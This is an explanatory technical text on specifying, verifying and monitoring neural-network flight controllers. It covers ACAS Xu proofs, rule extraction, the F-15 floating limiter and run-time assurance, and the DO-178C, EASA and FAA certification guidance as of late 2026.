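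Wrongly reporting that a property is proved is more dangerous than timing out. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such simple test for a claim that none exists. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, took second place. This shows that a capable verifier no longer takes years to write, though anyone relying on Vibecheck's proofs would still want to confirm them with an independently developed tool.

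Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because many solvers use exact real arithmetic while a flight computer rounds every operation. In the three-neuron example, the correction at d = 8 is exactly 2, the largest permitted value, so a tiny rounding error could make the network violate a row that had been proved. Since 2026, the organisers no longer let a counterexample overturn another tool's proof if it violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. For an aircraft, engineers can instead prove a slightly stricter row, such as one with a limit of 1.9. The example network fails that row at d = 8, so its designer would have to change its weights slightly.

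### Verifying the aircraft and the network together

A network could satisfy all ten ACAS Xu properties and still cause a collision by alternating between "weak left" and "weak right" every second. Each advisory may be defensible on its own, but the aircraft would fly nearly straight ahead. This example supports Clavière and colleagues' objection that it is usually impossible to write a comprehensive requirement for a network alone.

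Their closed-loop analysis follows the aircraft and the controller through time. It starts from a box of possible positions and headings, together with the current advisory, and repeats these steps for each second of flight:

1. Compute a larger box that contains every state the two aircraft can reach during that second.
2. Pass the box at the start of the second through the controller's calculations to find every advisory that might apply during the next second.
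3. Compute a box for the end of the second, and continue from there with each of these advisories.

If no box touches the 500-foot circle around the aircraft before the intruder leaves sensor range, every encounter that began in the first box is safe. The boxes also contain states the aircraft can't reach, so a failed proof does not mean a collision is possible.

The researchers divided the ways an intruder can enter a circle of 8,000 feet into 198,764 starting boxes, and split boxes that failed into smaller ones. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved safety for 90.3 per cent of the starting states, but only around 75 per cent for intruders approaching from the left or right. Checking Properties 3 and 4 could not reveal this difficulty, because they concern intruders directly ahead.

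The proof assumes that both aircraft fly at the same altitude, which involves only five of the 45 networks, that their speeds stay fixed at 700 and 600 feet per second, and that the intruder never turns. Closed-loop verification doesn't need a complete specification of the network, but it does need a model of everything around the network, and that model can be as incomplete as a specification.

Engineers can also choose a set of safe states and prove that the controller never takes the aircraft out of the set in one step. An aircraft that starts inside the set then stays inside indefinitely, so the proof doesn't have to follow the flight second by second. A 2026 competition benchmark combines the controller, the equations of motion and the description of the safe set in a single network, so an ordinary solver can check the step. A related benchmark on the stability of a small quadrotor replaces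 the equations of motion with a trained network, so a proof applies to the real quadrotor only as far as that network describes its motion correctly.

A closed-loop proof for the gyro would include the control law, the actuators and the airframe, so a change to any of them would require a new proof. A proof that cQ stays within 2 degrees per second of Est would still hold after such a change if the network and its input ranges stayed the same.

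### Reading rules out of a network

Engineers can also work in the opposite direction, by extracting rules from a trained network and comparing them with the requirement. *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks Used in a Safety Critical Application* (Darrah, Taylor and Skias, 2004) describes this approach for the network that learned online in NASA's F-15 programme. Each neuron in a dynamic cell structure network marks a point in the input space, and the neuron nearest to an input influences the output most. The network can add neurons as it learns.

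The algorithm assigns every training example to its nearest neuron. For each neuron, it then records the smallest and largest value of every variable among the assigned examples, and writes these ranges as an if-then rule. Two of the rules, from simulated F-15 flights, look like this with rounded numbers:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If Mach number is | 0.7393 to 0.7738 | 0.7740 to 0.7895 |
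| and altitude is | 20,271 to 21,234 | 19,860 to 20,264 |
| and angle of attack is | 2.15 to 2.46 | 1.83 to 2.14 |
| and sideslip is | −0.079 to 0.004 | −0.022 to 0.021 |
| then the effect of angle of attack on pitching moment is | 0.346 to 0.409 | 0.406 to 0.478 |

Darrah and colleagues compared such ranges with the limits in the project's requirements document. This can expose a poor starting point. For example, if the network begins with two neurons at zero, some rules may extend to speeds and altitudes outside the permitted flight envelope. Engineers can also compare neighbouring rules to see whether the output changes smoothly, a goal the requirements might state only in general terms.

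The rules are easy to read but describe the network imperfectly. In a test on a standard set of 150 iris flowers, rules and network agreed on 82 per cent of classifications. The researchers had not yet measured the accuracy of the flight rules. The rules would also fail the coverage check for SCR tables. At Mach 0.76 and an altitude of 20,000, neither the two rules above nor the paper's third rule applies, yet the network produces an output. More exact descriptions of each neuron's region would reduce the gaps, but Darrah and colleagues warn that such descriptions might be no easier to understand than the network's weights.

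The ranges come from recorded examples, so the network's output may also fall outside the stated range at some untested point in a rule's region. But an extracted rule has a precondition and a postcondition, so engineers could now check it with a solver, as they would a row of a table. If the network learns online, the result would apply only to a frozen copy, and they would have to repeat the proof after each change to the weights.

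## Checking the network in flight

A test or a proof applies only to the weights a network had at the time, so a network that keeps learning can converge and still break a requirement it once met. Alexander and colleagues trace this to two meanings of "better". In training, a network gets better when its overall error falls, but in verification a new version is better only if it is correct in every case where the old one was.

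Suppose the validated pitch rate may differ from the true rate by up to 2 degrees per second, and a network's error depends on what the aircraft is doing.

| | Cruise | Climb | Descent | Turn | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error before learning | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.61 |
| Error after learning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

Learning has more than halved the mean squared error, but the network now violates the requirement in every turn.

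Convergence is not certain either. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) noted that no analytical or formal method could then guarantee that learning would reach the best values within a given time. Learning may settle on values that no small change improves, even though better ones exist. Sensor noise can also spoil what a controller has learned. In steady flight, noise hides the small real changes in the measurements, and the learning algorithm begins to fit the noise. Engineers can switch learning off when the aircraft does not need it, or keep moving the controls slightly so that the measurements stay informative.

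Jacklin stresses that most such controllers are still deterministic, meaning that they behave the same way given the same starting values and inputs. But engineers can't predict the damage or weather the controllers will learn from, so Alexander and colleagues wanted to supplement testing with an analysis of the network based on assumptions about its future inputs. Engineers can also use a run-time monitor to keep checking the requirement during the flight.

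### What a monitor can know

In flight there is no simulator to supply the true pitch rate, so a monitor can only check that the validated rate cQ is within 2 degrees per second of Est, the value predicted from the other sensors. An error in Est also has worse consequences in flight. In the earlier example of inverted flight, a wrong formula made a healthy gyro look faulty. On the ground that error produces a misleading test result, but in flight it could take a good gyro or network out of use.

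Some requirements can only be checked after a delay. For example, a monitor can't check whether the aircraft is following the stick until the aircraft has had time to respond. If waiting that long is dangerous, the monitor has to check an earlier signal, such as the elevator command.

The computer also limits what a monitor can check. In NASA's F-15 programme, the Intelligent Flight Control System, engineers wanted to monitor the airframe with a model that predicted 45 component loads, but the model needed more memory than the flight control processor had. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues concluded in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that it would have made a poor on-board monitor anyway. The engineers kept adjusting its limits after comparing predictions with measured loads, and on board each adjustment would have meant changing and retesting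 the flight software. The engineers instead used the model to predict loads before each flight and to monitor them live in the control room.

In simulation, a monitor can simply log a violation, but in flight the software must also respond to it. For the invented gyro, the tables already compute Est, so if the gyro has failed and the network's cQ is more than 2 degrees per second away from Est, the software can send Est to the control law instead. The same tables then serve as monitor and backup. The network may improve on Est within the 2-degree-per-second margin, but a bad network can't move the validated rate more than that from Est.

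### Switching to a backup in time

A monitor that also intervenes provides what Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, call run-time assurance. It can take several forms:

- A filter makes small changes to the controller's command to keep the aircraft within its limits.
- A switching system flies a prepared safety manoeuvre and then returns control.
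- A latched system leaves the backup in control until stated conditions hold.

For a switch to a backup controller, the timing condition is

t_detect + t_switch + t_recover < t_limit.

The first term is the time from the start of the fault until the monitor responds, and the second is the time needed to connect the backup. The third is the time the backup needs to stop the aircraft moving toward the limit. The right side is the time from the start of the fault until the aircraft would cross the limit if nothing intervened.

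For example, an aircraft in level flight at 1 g might have a limit of 6 g. If a faulty network moves the elevator so that the acceleration rises by 10 g per second, the aircraft reaches that limit in 0.5 seconds. Connecting the backup takes one clock pulse, or 0.02 seconds, and the backup needs 0.3 seconds to stop the rise, so detection must take less than 0.18 seconds. The last column below assumes that the rise slows evenly to zero while the backup recovers the aircraft.

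| Detection time | Total | Timing condition | Peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 0.42 s | met | 3.7 g |
| 0.25 s | 0.57 s | not met | 5.2 g |
| 0.50 s | 0.82 s | not met | 7.7 g |

In the middle row, the timing condition is not met even though the aircraft stays below 6 g. The condition is conservative because it is calculated as if the acceleration kept rising at its maximum rate throughout the recovery. Engineers who can accurately predict the backup's response may use the predicted peak instead. The monitor in the bottom row waits until the acceleration reaches 6 g, which is always too late, however fast the computer is, because the acceleration continues past the limit during the recovery.

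### False alarms and late detection

Gusts and sensor noise also set off a monitor that reacts to the smallest sign of trouble, so engineers often require the sign to persist for several pulses. Suppose noise pushes a healthy signal past its threshold at 1 pulse in 100, independently of the other pulses. At 50 pulses per second, an hour of flight contains 180,000 pulses, so this would happen about 1,800 times an hour.

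| Successive pulses required | Added delay | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1,800 |
| 2 | 0.02 s | 18 |
| 3 | 0.04 s | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.08 s | 0.00002 |

Persistence prevents false alarms with little delay as long as the disturbances are independent. But a half-second gust can keep the signal past the threshold for 25 pulses in a row, and every monitor in the table would raise an alarm. Waiting longer than the gust would use up the entire 0.5 seconds of the previous example. The engineers would have to either raise the threshold, which delays the detection of real faults, or predict the effect of gusts better.

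False alarms can also be dangerous. The network may be what keeps a damaged aircraft controllable, and a backup designed for an undamaged aircraft may do worse. The F-15 programme mostly avoided this problem because its failures were simulated. Bomben and colleagues describe a disengagement as a transition to the "baseline aircraft", so the backup did not have to fly a damaged one. On an operational aircraft with a broken stabilator, the backup would have to fly with the damage.

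### The F-15's table of limits

The F-15's flight control system had four redundant channels, but the network ran on a single added computer. A single fault in that computer could produce a hardover, a command that moves a control surface rapidly and holds it in position. The pilots required that disengaging the network never change the acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from trimmed flight.

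Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe two monitors. The first compared the aircraft's state with a table of limits. The pilot selected one of two sets, which included the following:

| Quantity | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | −4 to 12 degrees | −4 to 12 degrees |
| Bank angle | ±90 degrees | ±180 degrees |
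| Pitch rate | ±45 degrees per second | ±60 degrees per second |
| Roll rate | ±75 degrees per second | ±300 degrees per second |
| Vertical acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Lateral acceleration | ±0.5 g | ±1 g |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 feet | 15,000 to 35,000 feet |

If any quantity left its range, the aircraft returned to its conventional control laws. In SCR this would be a very simple specification, with one long condition and two possible results. Its rows define where the experiment may take place, but not what the network should output inside that region.

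In simulation, the table failed to protect the aircraft from a hardover. After a sudden nose-up command, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. The 6 g trip point is above both limits in the table, so either the trip came late or this run used another setting. In a roll hardover, the lateral acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor left the network engaged, yet Larson and colleagues considered the aircraft's response unacceptable. Tighter limits would have tripped earlier, but they would also have ruled out the programme's intended 3 g and 4 g manoeuvres.

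### A limit that moves

The second monitor watched the network's roll, pitch and yaw commands instead of the aircraft's motion. This gained time because a command changes before the motion does. The engineers could not use a fixed limit on the command because they wanted to stop only commands that were both large and sudden. The network needs large commands to compensate for a jammed surface and quick ones to make small corrections.

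Their solution, the floating limiter, surrounds each command with a window that can move only slowly. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, give a formula for its upper edge U at step n:

U(n) = min(s(n) + Δ, U(n−1) + R·δt).

Here s is the command, Δ is the permitted distance from it, R is the greatest speed at which the edge may rise, and δt is the time between steps. The lower edge works the same way in the other direction. Inside the window, the command may change at any speed. If it reaches an edge, the limiter holds it there and starts a counter, and the network receives a signal to stop learning. If the command stays at the edge too long, the conventional laws take over. A command that rises slowly enough would never touch the moving edge, so a fixed outer range covers that case.

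Larson and colleagues list the constants for the pitch command, which is an angular acceleration. Its window has a Δ of 52 degrees per second squared. Before a failure, the edge may rise by only 1 degree per second squared each second. The counter runs for 0.10 seconds. If the command jumps from 0 to 200 degrees per second squared, the limiter passes on only about 52 and disengages the network 0.1 seconds later. If the aircraft followed the command exactly, its pitch rate would change by about 5 degrees per second in that time, compared with 20 without the limiter.

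After a simulated failure, the network legitimately needs to move much further, so the window must move faster. The engineers defined separate speeds for the first three seconds and for the time afterwards. For pitch, they depended on the failure:

| Simulated failure | First three seconds | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none, or stabilator locked at its trim position | 50 | 90 |
| stabilator locked 2 or 4 degrees from trim | 60 | 60 |
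| first set of canard failures | 1 | 1 |
| second set of canard failures | 20 | 20 |

(The stabilators are the movable tail surfaces, and the canards are small surfaces ahead of the wings.) The layout resembles an SCR condition table. However, the monitor could use the right row only because the experimenters had chosen the failure themselves. An operational aircraft would first have to detect and identify the failure, the kind of function that the West Virginia exercise of 2000 tried to specify for sensors.

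To test the limiter, the engineers simulated demanding manoeuvres and inserted a hardover at a different moment in each run, half a second apart. A 20-second manoeuvre produced 40 runs. They did not fly a test condition if the simulated loads exceeded 80 per cent of the design limit, unless further runs with recorded pilot inputs showed that the scripted stick movements had caused the high loads. In one case with a severe canard failure, vertical acceleration peaked at about 2.5 g with the limiter and 11 g without it. Without it, the predicted loads on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 per cent of the design limit.

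The limiter also caused false alarms. With the largest failures, it sometimes disengaged the network within a few computing steps of engagement, usually because of the pitch command. The problem disappeared when the engineers replaced the scripted stick movements used in those runs with inputs from a human pilot, who compensated for the reduced stability. Pilots could not pull the stick back faster than the window moved, but they could still fly ordinary manoeuvres such as gradually tightening turns.

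### A monitor with modes

Napolitano and colleagues at West Virginia University had earlier designed a broader monitor for the same programme and tested it in simulation. It sorted abnormal situations into nine categories. Categories 1 to 6 covered equipment failures, the flight envelope, the aircraft's motion and its configuration, and each showed a green or red flag. Categories 7 to 9 covered tracking errors, control surface activity and network activity, and could also show a yellow warning flag.

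The aircraft was always in one of three modes. In Nominal it flew on its conventional laws, in Research on the experimental ones, and in Failure on the experimental laws with a simulated failure. The report explains the transitions in prose and diagrams, but they fit a mode transition table:

| Old mode | Flags | Pilot's request | New mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | categories 1 to 7 all green | engage research laws | Research |
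| Research | all green | insert failure | Failure |
| Research | any red | none needed | Nominal |
| Failure | any red | none needed | Nominal |
| Failure | any yellow in categories 7 to 9 | none needed | Research |

The pilot could also return to a safer mode at any time. Written this way, the rules overlap, which a disjointness check would report. If the surface activity flag is red and the network activity flag is yellow, the last two rows require different modes. The designers presumably meant red to take priority, and adding "and none red" to the last row would remove the overlap.

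The monitor's first version computed its bounds from the recent average and standard deviation of each signal. A slowly growing oscillation increases the standard deviation, so these bounds can widen along with the fault they should catch. The monitor relaxed the bounds for a while after a failure was inserted, because the normal transient would otherwise have ended every experiment.

Napolitano and colleagues initially considered 36 signals for the tracking and network categories. Simulations showed that none was redundant, since any of them could be the first to reveal a problem. For example, one failure showed up in the network's output but not in the sum of its weights, while another showed up in the sum but not in the output. But they reduced the list to six, the tracking error and the network's output for each of the three axes, because a simpler monitor was easier to validate. More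 signals would have detected problems earlier. Tighter bounds on the remaining six could do the same, but with more false alarms.

### What the flights showed

In 2006, pilots flew the F-15 with the network learning and with simulated failures of the canards and left stabilator. They disengaged the network in 3 g turns, rolls and rolling reversals to test the return to conventional control laws. Bomben and colleagues report that all engagement and disengagement transients were benign. Loads mostly stayed below 70 per cent of the design limit, with a few peaks of up to 84 per cent on the ailerons. The team had excluded larger failures because a sudden return to the conventional laws would have jolted the aircraft too much.

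These flights are good evidence for the switch, but the evidence that the limiter stops a hardover comes from the simulations. To support the simulations, Larson and colleagues fed a pilot's recorded inputs from a flight into the simulator. The simulated motion closely matched the real motion, as did the network's commands, except for a very small yaw command.

The network's effect on handling was mixed, as Bosworth and Williams-Hayes also found. Pilots rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is excellent and 10 means loss of control, and used a separate scale for oscillations that the pilot's own corrections reinforce. They had to bring the gun sight onto another aircraft in a 3 g turn and hold it there. The following ratings compare flight without the network and with it:

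| Pilot and simulated failure | Bringing the sight onto the target | Holding it there | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A, severe canard failure | 4 → 3 | 3 → 2 | 2 → 1 |
| Pilot A, stabilator locked at trim | 5 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| Pilot B, stabilator locked 2 degrees from trim (pitch ratings) | 2 → 5 | 2.5 → 6 | 2 → 4 |

In the last row of the table, the network made a mildly damaged aircraft clearly harder to fly. Neither monitor had a limit for this, since both checked for violent commands and extreme motion. A monitor for handling would need a requirement such as a maximum delay or overshoot in the response to the stick, and it could check that requirement only after the aircraft had responded. A network may therefore stay within its safety limits and still control the aircraft poorly, so the absence of a safety alarm is weak evidence that the controller is correct.

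The flights also showed that the controller's behaviour could change after engagement. With the stabilator locked at trim, Pilot A found that handling in formation flight improved markedly after about 30 seconds, and the recorded weights changed substantially at the same time. An evaluation of only the first half-minute would not have represented the handling during the rest of the test.

### Confidence measures and stability proofs

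Other methods can add information without defining the required behaviour. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues developed a tool for the F-15 network that estimates the uncertainty of the network's output from the probability distribution of its weights. In a simulated canard failure, the interval around the output widened sharply when the failure occurred and narrowed as the network adapted. A pilot or a monitor could use a wide interval as a warning, but a narrow interval is weaker evidence that the output is acceptable, because an output can have low uncertainty and still violate the requirement.

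A mathematical proof also showed that the F-15 network's tracking error and weights would remain bounded. But the bound may be larger than the aircraft can tolerate, and Jacklin points out that nobody can calculate its size without a detailed model of the system. The proof also doesn't cover a computer fault that sends a command the network never calculated.

Such proofs may still be useful in a monitor. Tiwari, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, analyses a related controller by searching for a function V of the system's state that decreases at a fixed rate or faster until the error is acceptably small. He suggests generating a monitor from V once it is found. In flight, the monitor could calculate V repeatedly and raise an alarm if it stopped falling, which would mean that one of the proof's assumptions, such as a limit on the damage, no longer held.

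### Filtering the commands of a neural controller

Hobbs and colleagues apply run-time assurance to a network trained by reinforcement learning. The network would fly an unpiloted wingman into formation with a piloted aircraft, and a filter would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a permitted area. They propose the X-62 or a Learjet for the test. Their paper is a hazard analysis written before the system was built, so it has no flight results.

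The filter doesn't wait for the wingman to reach the minimum distance, because by then it may be closing too fast to stop. It uses a safe set of states from which the aircraft can still avoid the limit. Suppose d is the distance left before the minimum separation, v is the closing speed and a is the strongest possible braking. The wingman needs a distance of v²/2a to stop closing, so a suitable measure of safety is

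h = d − v²/2a,

which must not become negative. With 100 feet left, braking of 5 feet per second squared and a closing speed of 30 feet per second, stopping takes 90 feet and h is 10. At 35 feet per second stopping takes 122.5 feet. The wingman will then cross the minimum separation whatever it does, although it still has 100 feet left. The safe set thus has the timing condition built into it.

The filter also requires

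dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. Among the commands that satisfy this, the filter chooses the one closest to the network's command. In the example, if α(h) = h per second, the wingman must brake by at least 3.3 feet per second squared. If the network commands no braking, the filter sends 3.3. If the network commands 4, the filter changes nothing.

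This requirement consists of inequalities rather than a table. A table would be useful for deciding which inequalities apply in which phase of flight. Another part of the paper also resembles a table, a method that examines each control action for the ways it could be unsafe. Applied to the command "disengage the network", the questions are:

- Could the monitor give the command while the network is working properly?
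- Could it fail to give the command during a hardover?
- Could it give the command too early or too late?
- Could the backup stay in control for too short or too long a time?

The filter would add to the test aircraft's own protections. Safety trips switch off the experiment if the aircraft leaves a restricted envelope, and a safety pilot can take over at any time. An earlier test on the X-62, called Have Raider, used a conventional controller and carried an automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions. That system only recorded when it would have intervened, and the safety pilot was responsible for avoiding collisions. Recording without intervening is a safe way to measure how often a monitor would raise false alarms, but it can't test the recovery.

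### Generating monitors from requirements

A monitor is itself software and can contain mistakes, so engineers would rather generate it from the requirement than program it by hand. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts requirements in restricted English, with fixed places for the condition, the component, the timing and the required response. If the gyro's fault report may be two pulses late, the sentence would be roughly:

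When the gyro mode is Failed, the network shall, within 2 ticks, satisfy report = PitchGyro.

FRET translates the sentence into a formula of temporal logic. Copilot, a monitoring language that NASA also develops, describes a monitor as calculations on streams, sequences with one value per time step. It generates C code that uses a fixed amount of memory, which suits a flight computer. Another NASA program, Ogma, can turn FRET's requirements into Copilot monitors. When the monitor detects a violation, the generated code calls a function that the engineers wrote. They still have to design the backup and show that it meets the timing condition.

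FRET and Copilot don't use tables. Engineers could copy the gyro's Requirements Table into FRET one row at a time, but a list of sentences makes it harder to see that a case is missing. However, FRET handles two of the earlier difficulties well. A condition that begins with "when" takes effect at the moment it becomes true, like an @T event in SCR, but also if it is true at the start. The requirement would therefore cover a gyro that starts with a residual of 8, a case the original mode table missed. FRET can also check whether some controller could satisfy all the requirements using only the inputs it has received so far. This check would reject a requirement to report a fault before it occurs, although such a requirement counts as consistent under the definition for Requirements Tables.

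## What aviation certification asks of such a specification

Before a civil aircraft can carry a neural network in its flight controls, the manufacturer has to convince an authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe, that the software is safe. The usual route is to follow DO-178C, a guidance document that the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It lists objectives that developers must meet, and how many apply depends on how severe a failure could be. The levels of severity run from A, for software whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft, to E, for software with no effect on safety.

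### From a system requirement to tested code

DO-178C expects a chain of documents in which each link answers to the one before it. For conventional software that monitors the invented pitch gyro, the chain might look like this:

1. System requirement: the aircraft stays controllable after any one rate gyro fails.
2. High-level software requirement: if the gyro has disagreed with the prediction by more than 5 degrees per second for three pulses, the software reports a fault.
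3. Low-level requirement: at each pulse, compute |mQ − Est|, and add 1 to a counter if the result exceeds 5.
4. Source code: the few lines that do this.
5. Tests: inputs chosen from the requirements, with the expected results written down beforehand.

The developers record which code implements each requirement and which requirement each piece of code comes from, so they can find requirements that haven't been implemented and code that may do something nobody asked for. They also measure which parts of the code the tests have executed. If a branch never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the branch shouldn't be there.

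According to Rushby, the control algorithm has to be safe and its implementation has to be correct. The chain leaves the algorithm's safety to the control engineers, who establish it with a mathematical model of the aircraft. DO-178B, the previous version of the guidance, dealt with the implementation's correctness by requiring, in essence, that the code implement exactly what the specification states.

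Three of DO-178C's four supplements are relevant to requirement tables: those on model-based development, formal methods and tool qualification. Under the model-based supplement, an executable table would be a specification model, which should leave out design detail. A reviewer might ask whether the variable Count in the SCR tables is such a detail. The formal methods supplement lets a proof replace some tests if the notation has an exact mathematical meaning and the method never reports a false property as true. The tool qualification supplement concerns the program that runs the tables. If nobody checks the program's results by hand, the developers must show that it is trustworthy.

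### Where training breaks the chain

A trained network can still have a system requirement and a high-level requirement, but training replaces the low-level requirements. The source code is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the activation function. For a ReLU network, the loop contains one real decision, whether a neuron's input is positive. A few test inputs will execute every line and both outcomes of that decision, whether the network has three neurons or 300. Measured coverage is therefore complete for both good and bad networks, so it does not expose unwanted behaviour as it should.

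A neural network's weights determine its behaviour. A person chose each weight in the three-neuron network described earlier for a reason, but an algorithm chose the weights in an ACAS Xu network, and nobody can trace any single weight to a requirement.

SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE formed a joint committee on this problem in 2019. Its first document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analyzes how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrast software that humans design for other humans to audit with machine-developed designs, which are "not directly traceable to functional needs".

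### Which links a table can supply

A requirement table can supply several of the missing pieces, but not the link that training has broken.

| What an approval needs | What the table supplies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| verifiable requirements | conditions on measurable quantities | whether the conditions suit the aircraft |
| tests that trace to requirements | tests for every row and every limit | behaviour between the tested points |
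| expected results | a value or a permitted range | trust in the program that runs the table |
| a reason for each part of the design | nothing | why each weight has its value |
| sufficient training data | a list of cases the data must include | how many examples are enough |

Test cases follow directly from the gyro table: residuals of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, a disagreement that lasts two pulses, another that lasts three, and a gyro that recovers after the fault report. Each test traces to a row, so an auditor can see which rows have no test.

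With conventional code, a test at one input is often good evidence about nearby inputs. If the software handles a residual of 12 correctly, it will probably handle 11 and 13 too, because the same lines process all three. This inference is not safe for a neural network. The two-neuron version of the earlier network passes when the gyro reads 8, 10 or 12 above the prediction but fails at 13, even though all four values fall within one row. A test at the row's upper limit of 20 would have caught that fault, but another network could pass at both ends of a row and fail in the middle. For a frozen network, a proof over the whole row rules out such failures.

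Training data are a harder problem. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* lists the completeness and representativeness of data sets among the main challenges. A table helps engineers find gaps in the data. If they sort 100,000 training examples by the nine combinations of gyro and fault mode and find only 12 for loss of ground in the yaw gyro, they know where to collect more. But they can't tell from the table whether 1,200 would be enough, or whether the examples include realistic gusts, because a row defines the right answer and not how hard it is to learn.

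### When the weights keep changing

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) examined how this process applies to software that changes its behaviour in operation. The FAA published the study, by researchers at NASA and Honeywell, but did not adopt it as policy. The study starts from the premise that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. A table can specify correct behaviour for a learning network as well as for a frozen one. Predicting and verifying behaviour is harder for a learning network, because the weights it will use in operation don't exist yet.

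The researchers concluded that adaptive systems differ so much that it was extremely difficult to say in general how DO-178C applies to them, but that it was possible for a specific system. They therefore worked through the objectives for one example controller. They also proposed additional objectives for the system as a whole. This favours the West Virginia group's choice to specify the aircraft's response. Unlike a requirement on the network's internals, a requirement on the response, or on the accuracy of a validated measurement, stays the same whenever the weights change.

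Rushby doubts that anyone can write the specification when the purpose of learning is to cope with damage. Certification of any such controller has to rest on some assumption about the damage. It is conceptually an ordinary problem when that assumption holds, but for other damage engineers have only simulations, which he regards as weak assurance. One assumption he considers, damage to "any part of any one flight surface", leaves open whether the part came off cleanly or is still flapping. "Any one actuator" is clearer, but for that case he would rather build more fault tolerance into the aircraft. He concludes that useful assumptions are almost impossible to state, so the assumption may as well be that the aircraft is undamaged.

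In a table, such an assumption is a precondition. A row that begins "If part of the left stabilator is missing" covers too many different aircraft for one postcondition to be both useful and achievable. Failed gyros are easier to specify because loss of power and loss of ground each give a known reading, and engineers can produce both faults on a test bench. Rushby's argument is therefore strong against tables for structural damage but much weaker against tables for sensor faults, although slow drift shows that a list of sensor faults can also be incomplete.

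He also considers using a conventional controller while the aircraft is undamaged and switching to an adaptive one after damage. He thinks that nobody could certify an automatic switch and that pilots would never use a manual one.

Rushby sees more promise in using adaptation on an undamaged aircraft. A conventional controller often needs as many as 30 sets of parameters for different speeds, heights and weights, and each set has to be certified. Under the Simplex architecture, a few crude but safe controllers would keep the aircraft within safe limits, and an adaptive controller would improve performance inside them. The specification then only has to describe an undamaged aircraft.

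One of Jacklin's objections remains: learning software is not a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm. He stresses, however, that most such controllers would respond the same way if the same flight were repeated.

### What researchers had studied by 2018

*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers published between 2011 and 2018 and compared them with the goals of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The standard highly recommends formal methods for the most critical systems, but at the time it did not recommend AI, so it offered no way to verify a neural controller.

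Correctness, completeness, freedom from intrinsic faults and fault tolerance had received the most attention. One of the review's main themes was the completeness of testing, which is not the same as a requirement covering every case. A network can pass thorough tests derived from a requirements table even if the table is missing a row.

No paper in the review focused on defence against common cause failure, in which one mistake defeats two safeguards at once, as the shared formula error did in inverted flight. The review predates much of the work on proofs and Requirements Tables discussed above.

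### The rules in late 2026

No binding European rule for neural networks in flight controls is in force yet. EASA published the second issue of its guidance in March 2024. It offers a first set of usable objectives and is explicitly not definitive, but EASA can already refer to it in individual certification projects. It covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue (EASA, 2026), open for comment until 12 August, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation (Level 3).

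EASA's formal rules are still at the proposal stage. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA's responses were still pending. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

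The SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing a standard called ARP6983/ED-324. A first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page had listed a target of 31 December 2026. It is unclear whether the standard has been published.

The FAA sets out its position in the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) reported the roadmap's release in August 2024, and no later version was found. The roadmap contains principles and plans but no method of approval. The FAA calls a frozen network "learned AI" and one that adapts in operation "learning AI".

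The table below compares the roadmap with the committee's slides and with a paper that EASA (2026) wrote for a September conference of civil aviation directors.

| | Requirements | Operating conditions | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, September 2026 | define them and verify the system against them | declare an operational domain, and show evidence for normal, abnormal and edge cases | no specific rule; monitor the system for degraded performance and drifting data |
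| ARP6983/ED-324, draft of August 2025 | set them at system level to guide performance, data quality and process | not described in the slides | excluded from the first issue |
| FAA roadmap, 2024 | use existing aviation requirements unless they prove inadequate | those in existing rules | develop separate assurance methods for it |

EASA concedes in the same paper that requirements passed down from the system to its parts may not fully describe the behaviour of a learned component. Clavière and colleagues raise a similar objection to specifying a network's output. EASA keeps the requirements and adds evidence about the data and the learning process.

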